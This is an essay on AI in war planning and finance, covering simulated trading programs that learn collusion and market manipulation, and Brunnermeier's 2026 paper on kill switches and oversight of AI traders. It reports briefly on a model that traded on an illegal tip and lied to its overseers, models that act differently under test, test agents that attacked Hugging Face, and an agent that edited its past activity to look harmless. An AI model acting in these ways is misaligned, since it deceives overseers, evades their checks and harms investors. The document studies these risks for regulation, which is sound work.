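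Maven, the best-documented American targeting system, combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American army corps used it to do work that had taken more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. American forces reportedly relied on it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

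Maven began as a system for analysing images, and most of what is known about it does not concern language models. Newspapers reported during the war that it had come to include Anthropic's Claude, but the military has published little about what the model contributed. Israel's Lavender, which helped generate targets in Gaza, is also a different kind of system. Early reports claimed officers had only seconds to check its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

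Although a staff of twenty has obvious advantages over one of two thousand, it may be a poor fallback if the system fails or commanders stop trusting it. Twenty people cannot do the work by hand, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that they will gradually forget how to do it.

There is much less public evidence about AI in decisions to go to war. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have edited two collections of articles on the subject. In the first, published in 2024, they set out four worries: that AI will displace human judgement, that leaders will defer to it, that nobody will be able to explain its advice, and that it will disrupt the organisations that use it. They returned to these worries in *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), their introduction to the second collection, and treated the use of AI in such decisions as a change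 governments should prepare for now.

A language model can influence a decision to use force even if no leader hands that decision over to it. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise a rival's troop movements, a second official might put the summary into a briefing, and a president might read the briefing without knowing that a model helped write it. A rule that only people may decide to use force would not prevent this.

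The philosopher Neil Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) raises a further objection, about what using AI to estimate a war's chance of success could do to leaders' judgement. Under the just-war tradition, leaders should go to war only if they have a reasonable prospect of success. But an estimate of 70%, for example, depends on what counts as success, which leaders have to decide for themselves.

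## Experiments with trading programs that learn

The language models in Payne's war games wrote out their reasoning, though it did not always match what they did. Many trading programs that learn from experience produce no reasoning. People wrote the rules that the high-frequency programs of 2010 followed, so someone with the code could have looked them up, but a program that learns by trial and error may follow a strategy that nobody wrote. Economists have begun putting such learning programs into simulated markets to see what they do.

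### How a program finds a strategy

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that pay. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can distinguish (a state) and a column for every action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the profit that an action will bring in that state, now and later. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

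new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here *s* is the state, *x* is the action and π is the profit the program has just made. The market's new state is *s*′, and max Q(*s*′, *x*′) is the highest entry in that state's row. α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and ρ sets how much future profits count.

Suppose that in some state the table values a large purchase at 50 and a small one at 49. The program makes the large purchase, earns only 2, and ends up in a state whose best entry is 40. If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the new value of the large purchase is

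0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 40) = 48.8.

The next time the program is in the first state, it will normally choose the small purchase. No programmer wrote a rule telling it to trade cautiously.

A program that always chose the highest entry might miss a better action, so it sometimes acts at random. This is called exploration, and its probability falls towards zero as training continues. Eventually the table hardly changes and the program's strategy settles.

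Anyone with access to the table can read it, but reading it doesn't show what several such programs will do together, because each program's profits depend on what the others have learned so far.

### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market for such programs by extending a standard model from the economist Albert Kyle. Each round has a new asset, whose true value everyone learns at the end of the round. There are four kinds of participant:

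- **Speculators** know the value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. The Q-learning programs play this role.
- **Noise traders** buy or sell random amounts.
- **Information-insensitive investors** ignore the news and buy more when the price is low.
- **The market maker** sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that keeps down both its pricing errors and the cost of holding the asset.

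Each program's state consists of the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. The programs cannot communicate and have no information about who else is trading.

Speculators with good news have a problem, because buying raises the price they pay. Imagine that an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, that only two speculators know this, and that each lot they buy raises the price by $1:

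| Lots bought | Rise in price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 and $15 |

Two competing speculators buy four lots each, since neither can gain by changing alone. In a cartel they would buy three each, but either could then make $20 by buying a fourth lot at the other's expense.

The usual index of collusion shows where the average profit lies between these two benchmarks:

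Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If the two speculators averaged $17.40 each, the index would be 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7.

Collusion also affects people who trade on the price. In the example, competing speculators move the price $8 of the $12 towards the true value, while the cartel moves it only $6, so the price reflects less of what the speculators know. The market also becomes less liquid. When speculators trade less on each piece of news, an order of a given size may signal bigger news, so the market maker changes the price more in response.

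### Punishment and shared mistakes

The programs made more than the competitive profit under a wide range of conditions, but they did so in two different ways.

When there were few random orders and many information-insensitive investors, the last round's price was a good indication of how aggressively the speculators had traded. The programs settled into trading cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. This punishes a speculator that buys an extra lot, because the purchase pushes the price up, the others respond by trading aggressively, and the lost profits outweigh the original gain. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and worked out the theory for human cartels in the 1980s.

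Early in training, when their rivals act mostly at random, aggressive trading is profitable and gets high Q-values. As the randomness fades, all the programs trade aggressively at once, so profits and Q-values fall. Occasional exploration then leads to higher Q-values for cautious trading, but only in states that follow a moderate price move. The programs start to trade cautiously in those states, which keeps price moves moderate and makes the same states recur. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the higher Q-value, so the programs go back to it without reasoning about punishment.

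When many orders are random, the price no longer shows what the speculators did, so punishment doesn't work. The programs often colluded anyway, because they all made the same mistake.

For example, suppose that aggressive trading earns either 40 or −20 with equal chances, cautious trading always earns 8, and future profits are ignored. Aggressive trading is better on average, and its value in the table is correct at 10. But if α is 0.1, one loss lowers that value to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. This is less than 8, so the program switches to cautious trading. It updates only the values of actions it takes, so the 7 stays in the table. A gain would have raised the value to 13, but the program would then have kept trading aggressively, and two losses in a row would have brought the value below 8. The program can correct the mistake while it is still exploring early in training, but not after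 exploration has stopped.

A single program that makes this mistake gives up some profit. If all of them make it, they all trade cautiously and can earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the shared mistake "artificial stupidity". This is how the two compare, including some results from an earlier version of the paper:

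| | Punishment through prices | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Few random orders and many information-insensitive investors | Many random orders, or few such investors |
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Fewer random orders | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

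Both mechanisms reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) notes that the programs colluded when noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate.

A regulator would need to know which mechanism was at work, because the simulations suggest that choosing a remedy without knowing this could make things worse. For example, a reform that drew in more amateurs whose orders were close to random would make punishment harder but could make the shared mistake more common. Driving the amateurs away could have the opposite effect. Nobody has tried either approach in a real market for this purpose.

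### Doubts about the collusion result

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: speculators earn more than the competitive profit by trading cautiously, and any one of them could gain for one round, at the others' expense, by trading less cautiously. Dou and colleagues concede that the shared mistake might not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research. Other investors lose money whether or not the behaviour is called collusion, but the term matters a great deal in court.

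A more serious doubt is that the result may depend on how the programs learn. In the experiments, every program used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but isn't essential. They also suggest that firms would stick to simple algorithms, because a better one would start a race that destroyed everyone's profits. This is hard to believe, because trading firms have spent heavily to be a few microseconds faster than one another.

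The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that set prices for goods. When a program updated its estimates of the value of actions it had not taken, as well as the one it had, prices ended up much closer to the competitive level. This requires working out what the other actions would have earned, which is difficult in a financial market.

### Programs that make bubbles

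In a second set of experiments, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used programs that plan, anticipating how the market will develop instead of only reacting to past results. Goldstein reports that these programs learned to manipulate prices together at the expense of price followers, investors who buy because the price has been rising.

Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. The programs buy together and drive the price to $104, which attracts price followers, who push it to $107. The programs sell to the followers as the price rises and as it falls back to $102. If the programs bought at an average of $102 and sold at an average of $105, they made $3 a share, and the followers hold shares they overpaid for.

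*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), the paper on these experiments, gives two reasons why speculators should find it hard to cooperate in this way. Once the bubble is large, sticking to the plan is no longer in each speculator's interest. And if no large bubble forms, the others cannot strongly punish a speculator that failed to do its part. The programs overcame both problems with a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating. The danger was greatest when price followers traded heavily.

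A single learning program may be enough to manipulate a market. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a market in which one such program traded alongside 20,000 retail traders who copied one another. The program found a strategy of repeated manipulation. According to the paper, this result requires square-root price impact, meaning that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Studies of real markets find roughly the same relationship.

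Other kinds of AI may behave differently. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do and did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders create in the laboratory. But researchers have produced bubbles with language models, and made the bubbles larger or smaller by changing the models' instructions.

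### A run on a simulated fund

Brunnermeier cites *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, for the finding that Q-learning programs coordinate more than language models do. The paper supports this only under some conditions, and its experiment was about runs on a fund rather than collusion on prices.

Investors in the simulated fund choose whether to take their money out early. If many do, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear that loss. In theory, everyone should leave when the fund's investments are weak enough and stay when they are strong enough. In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both stable outcomes, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

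When the programs could see how strong the investments were, the Q-learners all switched from staying to leaving at the same threshold. In the middle range, some language models left and others stayed. They had the same instructions but formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

The ranking changed when each investor received slightly different information about the investments. The language models then behaved much as the theory predicts, leaving when their information fell below a common threshold. The Q-learners settled into a state in which some of them always left. Which type of program coordinates better depends on what information the programs have, so a regulator who had seen only one version of the experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

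Anand and colleagues also tested investments that could occasionally fail completely but had the same average return. This made little difference to the language models, but the Q-learners began leaving sound funds. They occasionally lost a lot by staying, and then stopped trying it. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after the idea that someone burned once avoids the stove even when it's cold. Much the same learning error made the speculators in the trading experiment richer, but here it made the investors poorer and the fund less stable.

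Language models that set prices for competing sellers also learned to collude in an experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, which Anand and colleagues cite. Replacing Q-learners with language models would therefore not reliably prevent collusion.

### Detecting it

To prove collusion under American antitrust law, prosecutors look for an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to fix prices using pricing software. Q-learning speculators make no agreement and leave no messages. The firms that own them may not know that the programs are colluding, and it is unclear how the law applies in such cases.

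A regulator could look at the results instead, but calculating the index of collusion requires knowing what profits would be under competition. Dou and colleagues can calculate those profits because they designed the market and know the asset's value and the amount of random trading. A regulator knows neither. Cautious trading is also not suspicious in itself, because any large investor tries not to move the price.

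Trading patterns can also have more than one explanation. In July 2025 India's securities regulator temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets, alleging that it had manipulated a share index by buying heavily in the morning and selling later in the day, while holding options that profited from the moves. The firm denied this, saying the trades were ordinary arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between related markets. If a learning program had chosen those trades, investigators would have had no trader's intentions to examine.

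Experiments let researchers answer some questions that they can't answer from trading records, such as how other programs react when one is forced to depart from its usual strategy. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in 2020 with Q-learning programs that set prices for goods. When they made one program cut its price, its rival cut too, and over the following rounds both returned to high prices. This shows that the rival was punishing the price cut, because programs that were cautious only because of a shared mistake would not have responded this way. Researchers can also change the amount of noise or the number of speculators and rerun the market thousands of times.

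In Brunnermeier's terms, such a test can show that someone who claims to understand a program doesn't, even though the program's table can't be translated into human reasons. Supervisors could in principle require firms to provide their programs for testing. The results would apply only to the conditions tested, and a program that kept learning could change afterward.

Goldstein argues that the experiments are a good guide to real markets because the programs, unlike human volunteers, can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning program, but some language models do behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Even a program that can't detect a test may produce different results in a different market. The pricing programs in Calvano's experiment typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, in a market whose rules never changed.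 A real trading program has to learn while its rivals, the news and regulations change.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes.

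Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. In an early version of the study, the increase appeared about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn to avoid competing.

The researchers could not inspect the software, so this does not prove that it learned to collude. Software that simply matches a rival's price cuts within minutes could also raise prices, because a station would then gain little from cutting. German law requires stations to report price changes to a central database, from which apps publish them, so each station can easily watch its rivals. The evidence therefore bears mainly on the punishment mechanism, and punishment is much easier under these conditions than in a market with many anonymous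 traders.

### What supervisors know about AI trading

AI is already involved in trading, but public evidence rarely shows what it decides. Dou and colleagues cite an SEC-approved order type on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning to adjust how long an order must wait before it can trade, not to choose what to buy or sell. They also mention trading bots on digital platforms and growing use of AI by hedge funds. They recount that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said high-frequency programs already cooperated without human input, but this was an observation rather than a measurement.

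The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in November 2024 in which 75% of financial firms said they used AI. Only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey covered the whole financial industry, including insurance and customer service, so its results are weak evidence about trading. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use.

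Goldstein wrote in 2026 that researchers still have no data on which traders use which algorithms. So there is no good evidence that learning programs collude in financial markets, but this is only weak evidence that they don't, because nobody can identify the programs. At the same forum, Tobias Adrian of the IMF called the lack of explanations a key challenge for supervisors, according to Daily Sabah, although he was talking about loans made by AI systems rather than trading.

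### Calm markets and faster crises

Speed matters more to officials who may have to intervene than collusion, which mostly costs other investors money. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make markets calmer most of the time and crises much faster. As Anand and colleagues summarise their reasoning, AI systems process information well, rely on similar data and act quickly, so a market can switch more abruptly from stability to crisis.

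After a small shock, trading programs that learn may quickly work out that little has changed and buy whatever nervous people are selling, which steadies the price. After a large one, they may all conclude at about the same time that others are likely to sell, and each does better by selling first. People are slower and disagree more, which can turn a minor scare into a bigger one but also gives the authorities time to respond. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

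In September 2022 the Bank of England used the five days after the mini-budget to talk to fund managers, work out what was happening and design its purchases. If programs had been managing the funds and had foreseen the forced selling, they might have sold on the afternoon of the mini-budget. The Bank's staff could not have prepared their response overnight, so they would have needed one ready beforehand.

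The experiments support parts of this argument. When Anand's Q-learners had access to the fund's strength, they all left at the same threshold, the kind of abrupt change that Danielsson and Uthemann predict. The language models all left at the same threshold only when their information differed slightly, although one might expect identical information to make them more alike.

The prediction of calm is less certain because it assumes that the programs respond correctly to small shocks, and the Q-learners that left sound funds did not. If real trading programs shared an error like that, they could start a run over something harmless just as quickly.

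## The 2026 Jackson Hole paper on AI traders and central banks

Economists could explain why simulated trading programs colluded because they had built the market and could rerun it. In the paper he presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers a market in which trading programs can predict people's behavior but people can't explain what the programs do. He also describes how this loss of understanding could lead to further loss.

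### Hidden facts and hidden reasoning

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one person knows a fact that another does not. The buyer of a used car may not know whether it is defective, but he knows what a breakdown is, so he can hire a mechanic or ask for a warranty. Two bond traders who disagree about whether interest rates will rise next month still agree on what a rise would be. Contracts, audits and disclosure rules all rely on this shared understanding.

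Asymmetric understanding means that one party can predict how the other will respond in the situations that matter, while the other's best available model of the first keeps producing wrong predictions. Disclosure may not help in this case. Brunnermeier thinks AI agents could gain this advantage over people because they learn from much of what people have written about themselves and can find strategies that no person has tried. People would keep some advantages, such as local and private knowledge that is not in the training data.

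An auditor who finds a dishonest trader's hidden trades can usually work out what he was doing. With an AI agent, the auditor may have a record of every trade and every number inside the program and still not know what rule produced the trades.

Brunnermeier doesn't count thinking further ahead as asymmetric understanding. In some guessing games, one player predicts what the other will do and goes one step beyond it. He excludes this case because both players have the same picture of the game, and the slower one could follow the extra step if someone explained it.

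### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators thought it was a mistake, but it later helped the program win. AlphaGo had evaluated the position correctly, while the experts' understanding of Go led them to misjudge it until they worked out what the move achieved.

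Asymmetric understanding therefore requires an unexplained decision rule, because people stop misreading a program once someone can translate its rule into terms they can use. The program must also understand the people it deals with. A faulty program that trades erratically is unexplained but can't predict anyone, and two AI traders that can't read each other are equally ignorant. Rules of thumb must also fail against the program. Doctors could use them for aspirin because the drug didn't adapt to what the doctors did.

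AlphaGo doesn't quite fit Brunnermeier's definition, which requires the program to understand its opponent's responses, because he shows only that it understood the game. A strong move in Go may be strong against any opponent, but a trader's profits depend on what other traders do. On the other hand, people might take much longer to catch up with a trading program than they did with AlphaGo, because Go's rules never change and the commentators could study the finished game at leisure.

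### Asking the model to explain itself

People can ask a language model to explain its decision, but the explanation is another output of the same model and may not describe what produced the decision. Payne's war games had the same problem. Brunnermeier calls such explanations "cheap talk" at one point, but elsewhere he says they can be useful if people test them by varying the inputs or examining the model's internal workings.

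His second view is easier to defend. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the stated reason is low income. The bank can test this by resubmitting the application with a higher income. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. An approval would show that income mattered, but not how the model combined it with everything else.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip about a share. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers. Someone could have caught the lie by comparing its account with the messages it had received, without knowing how the model worked. But such checks are less reassuring with models that behave differently when they detect a test. The experiments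 Brunnermeier cites don't show how common this behaviour is in ordinary use.

### The broken inversion

Investors often learn from prices by working backwards. Suppose shares in a drug company cost $100, and a few investors learn privately how a trial has changed their value. If the news is worth *s* dollars a share and traders know that half of such news reaches the price on the first day, the price will be

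P = 100 + s/2.

When the price rises to $104, a trader who knows this rule can reverse it to find *s* = 2 × (104 − 100) = $8. The shares are worth $108, so she buys.

Now suppose a learning program does the informed trading and she doesn't know its rule. It might trade so aggressively that the price overshoots, or push the price the wrong way first in order to buy or sell at a better price later:

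| How the price responds to the news | What a price of $104 implies | True value |
|---|---|---|
| It moves half as far | Good news worth $8 | $108 |
| It moves twice as far | Good news worth $2 | $102 |
| It moves half as far, in the wrong direction | Bad news worth $8 | $92 |

The trader sees the same price in all three cases and can't tell whether to buy or sell. Brunnermeier calls this the broken inversion. The information has affected the price, but outsiders can't extract it. He expects this to make index funds less attractive, because their investors rely on prices to reflect other people's research. Less sophisticated investors might leave the market.

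But the trader doesn't need to know why a program follows its rule. If the rule is stable, she can estimate it by comparing past news with past prices. The inversion fails only if the rule keeps changing, or if programs deliberately mislead anyone who tries to learn it.

It can also break without AI. In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, partly because many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall. The economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland later argued that other investors could mistake such sales for a sign of bad news. The strategy was publicly known, but investors didn't know how much of the selling came from it.

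### Who buys when prices fall

Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90 without any public news. If the seller only needs cash, the share is still worth $100 and a buyer gains $10. If the seller knows something bad, the share may be worth $80 and the buyer loses $10. A trader who has good reason to think the seller needs cash will buy, which slows the fall. If she considers the two explanations equally likely, she expects to gain nothing and stays out.

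Brunnermeier argues that people who can't explain a price move caused by AI traders will be reluctant to bet against it. After a fall, those who have to show results quickly have another reason not to buy yet, because the price may fall again before it recovers. With fewer buyers, a small shock can move prices further.

This is plausible, but people can understand why prices are falling and still not buy. In 2022 hedge funds recognised the fire sale of British government bonds but mostly waited. AI might also do better than people. In his response at the symposium, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan asked whether AI could provide liquidity while people were panicking.

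In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that a trading program is more likely to sell immediately if it predicts that help from the authorities will arrive too late. If he is right, support that starts automatically could prevent some runs.

### A central bank and a market that read each other

A central bank mainly controls a very short-term interest rate. To influence the cost of mortgages and company loans, it tells traders how it will respond to changes in the economy, and they adjust long-term rates in advance. The central bank then watches those rates because they also reflect what traders know.

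The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin compared this to a hall of mirrors, because the rates a central bank studies already include traders' reactions to it. Suppose long-term rates rise by 0.3 percentage points after a central bank speech. If the bank estimates that the speech caused 0.2 points of the rise, it can treat the other 0.1 as news about the economy. But to make that estimate, it needs to know how traders interpret its speeches. Otherwise it can't rule out that the speech caused the whole rise.

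Brunnermeier expects AI to make this relationship lopsided. AI agents can study every speech and set of minutes a central bank has published, and the economists Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair have already used language models to simulate the committee that sets American interest rates. Brunnermeier thinks the central bank would have much less success working out how the agents respond to it, even with AI tools of its own.

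The greater danger is that traders could borrow so much that raising interest rates would cause a financial crisis, so the central bank may not dare do it. Economists call this financial dominance. Brunnermeier fears that AI agents could create this situation deliberately, and that officials would recognise it only when they had no choice but to help.

He gives no example of AI doing this, but British pension funds accidentally put the Bank of England in a similar position in 2022. In that case, fund managers could at least explain what was happening.

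### Two loops

Brunnermeier describes two loops that could widen the gap between AI's understanding and society's. In the learning loop, people delegate more tasks to AI, which gives AI companies more data to learn from. The companies use the data to improve their systems, so people delegate still more. He cites Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who observed that users of a language model hand over valuable knowledge in their questions before they receive an answer.

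The complexity loop begins when many institutions use AI agents that people can't explain. As the agents respond to one another, the market as a whole becomes harder to follow. People who can't keep up delegate more decisions to AI, which makes the market even harder to follow.

Society's understanding could also fall, because it depends on institutions that people can justifiably trust, and convincing fakes and cyberattacks damage that trust. Brunnermeier expects understanding to drop at first and recover as people build new institutions. But if AI advances too quickly, society may reach a tipping point at which it no longer understands enough to regulate AI, and the gap then widens by itself. He does not conclude that AI development has to slow down, because helping society learn faster would also narrow the gap.

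Dependence makes recovery harder because people forget the old way of doing things. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way without it. When a power cut hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and people could pay only with the cash they still had.

A loop of this kind can stop on its own. Suppose that each time people hand another 1% of decisions to AI, the added complexity makes them hand over a further 0.5%. An initial 10% then grows to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20% and stops there. If each 1% instead leads to another 1%, people keep delegating until no decisions are left. The same arithmetic determined whether forced sales of British bonds would die out.

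Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Brunnermeier illustrates the gap with curves that aren't based on data, and he calls for researchers to measure and track it. He also says that the harmful effects on society's understanding will outweigh the helpful ones at first, but doesn't show why. He explains how a cumulative loss could happen, but doesn't show that one has begun.

### Why the kill switch is partly an illusion

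An official can use a kill switch on a system that nobody understands, but stopping a trading program partway through a trade can leave its owner exposed to losses. Suppose a program has bought $100 million of shares and is selling futures to protect against a fall in their price. If the supervisor switches it off after it has sold $60 million of futures, $40 million of the shares are still unprotected, and the owner loses $2 million if prices fall 5%. If this happens to many firms at once, their lenders make margin calls while the programs that normally buy and sell are switched off.

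Brunnermeier doubts that human traders could take over from the programs, just as cash couldn't replace electronic payments everywhere at short notice. Danielsson and Uthemann add that an AI strategy might span several markets in a way no person could unwind. Halting trading in one market could leave the rest of the strategy running.

AI traders could also learn to exploit trading halts, for example by triggering one to shut out rivals or by preparing for the auction that restarts trading.

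A switch is also useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In a market, many other traders would have reacted to a program's mistakes by then. In another test that Brunnermeier describes, an AI agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which could make such delays longer.

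### Separate venues

Brunnermeier calls the kill switch only partly an illusion because it would work better if people had somewhere else to trade. He proposes a slow venue for simple orders, without AI traders, alongside a fast one that AI traders would dominate. If the fast venue failed, the regulator could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow venue. People would also keep their trading skills by using them every day, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

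Dividing buyers and sellers between two venues makes the market less liquid in normal times. The slow venue might also be too small when people needed it. If it handled 5% of all trading, moving everything there would multiply its volume by twenty. Moving only essential trades would help, but someone would have to decide in advance which trades were essential.

Sending AI orders to a separate venue wouldn't stop price information from passing between venues. The 2010 fall in E-mini futures spread to shares because traders compare prices in different markets. If the price in the AI venue collapsed, people in the slow venue would see it and hesitate to pay the old price.

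Keeping AI out would also be difficult, because a trader could ask an AI system for advice and type in the order herself. Rajan questioned whether the contest will be between people and AI rather than between people who all use AI. A venue that held an auction every few minutes could remove AI's advantage in speed without anyone checking whether a person or an AI had chosen each trade. This would help with sudden crashes, but wouldn't stop AI from understanding the market better than people do.

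### Rules, chance and signatures

Detailed rules give an AI trader more to exploit. Suppose a regulator limits a firm's value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. A strategy that earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $100 million on the other shows no loss on this measure, because the bad day is too rare to count. The strategy earns about half a million dollars a day on average, but one bad day might bankrupt the firm. A program could find it simply by maximising profits within the limit.

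Closing each loophole as it appears may not work. Danielsson and Uthemann recall Eurisko, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, but could stop it only by telling its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he was no longer welcome.

Brunnermeier therefore wants strict, blunt rules, though he admits they are a retreat because they penalise good and bad risks alike. Haldane's evidence on simple rules was mixed, since a plain leverage ratio predicted the failures of large banks but not small ones. Danielsson points out that any known, fairly fixed rulebook is a good target for AI, which might find forms of borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing. A simple rule can also be a target, so it works best when it limits something hard to disguise.

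**Randomisation** would make the authorities harder to predict. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whom they would rescue, so that banks couldn't rely on help. Brunnermeier expects AI to infer the hidden rule from past decisions, and concludes that only truly random decisions, within announced limits, would still work.

Suppose a bank can take a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $200 million. If the central bank always covers the loss, the bank gains an average of 0.9 × 10 = $9 million. If the central bank covers it only half the time, the average is 9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = −$1 million, so the bank has a reason to refuse even if it knows the odds exactly.

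But officials would then have to act on the random result. Brunnermeier himself says that a promise not to rescue banks isn't credible, and officials who feared another Lehman would hardly let a bank fail because of a coin toss. Randomising is more useful where either result is tolerable. For example, he suggests randomising the exact time at which an auction clears to make collusion harder.

**Human authorisation** requires a person to approve any trade above a set threshold, so that someone is liable for it. If the threshold is so low that the approver receives 1,000 requests a day, spending thirty seconds on each would take more than eight hours, and the approver will probably start approving them without checking. If the threshold is too high, the program may trade without approval when a check matters most.

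Someone who can't understand a trade can't judge whether to approve it, so the rule restores liability but not control. She could still reject an order that was obviously too large for the firm, but a fixed limit could do that too.

### Testing the loss of a model

Brunnermeier also wants central banks to run a stress test in which a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or suddenly becomes unavailable. Banks would have to show whether they could switch to a rival model or an older version and keep their most important functions going. In his slides, he cited the withdrawal of the AI model Mythos in June 2026 as an example of such dependence on a model.

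This is his most practical proposal, because nobody has to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Supervisors only need to know who uses it, what for, and what they would do without it. The results would depend on comparing the answers, because if every bank planned to switch to the same rival, that company might not be able to serve them all. The Bank of England found mismatched plans of this kind when it asked fifty firms about a crisis.

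Brunnermeier would also make it easier to switch between AI companies. Rajan objected that Brunnermeier's measures against concentrated ownership could make models more alike, even though diversity among them might reduce other risks. A bank that can easily switch to a nearly identical model can keep operating if the first company goes offline, but switching won't protect it from an error that both models share.

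### Authorities that can't switch off their own AI

Supervisors may also come to depend on AI. Brunnermeier suggests they should always have a more capable model than the firms they supervise, but they would then have to rely on a system they might not understand either.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe how this dependence could develop. An authority starts by using AI for routine work, where data is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. The AI does well, so officials trust it with harder tasks. Even if they insist that it only gives advice, that advice can amount to a decision when the AI offers one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Eventually it performs so many vital functions that switching it off seems too dangerous.

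Officials' trust in AI would rest on its performance in areas such as fraud and routine compliance, which is poor evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in about one year out of 43, so a model has far fewer examples to learn from. Danielsson calls this wrong-way risk, because AI has the least data on the situations in which officials need it most. He also expects most authorities to use the same few models as the firms they supervise. If a model misses a danger, the firms' reports and the supervisor's own analysis will all omit it, and officials may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

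Most authorities are not yet this dependent. Danielsson says they adopt AI more slowly than private firms. He and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different models from the ones those firms use and consult several suppliers. Authorities could also practise working without AI to check whether they still know how.

### How far the argument goes

Brunnermeier presented his paper as a speculative working outline about extreme scenarios. He says that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks, since it could offer cheap financial advice, detect fraud and help supervisors check thousands of rules for contradictions. It could also increase people's understanding. He notes that Go players made better and more original moves after AlphaGo's victory. (He also thanked an AI model, Claude Fable, for its comments on the paper.)

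In his talk, he showed a prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that "within a decade, no human on the planet will understand the financial system." Like the claim that nobody understands the economy, this is incomplete until someone specifies which question about the system people won't be able to answer.

Rajan pointed out that the world is already complicated and asked whether AI would make it qualitatively different. People's decisions are hard to explain too, and people don't always do what their employers want. Regulators already require capital, collateral and limits on borrowing, which protect against losses whether or not anyone can explain the decisions that caused them.

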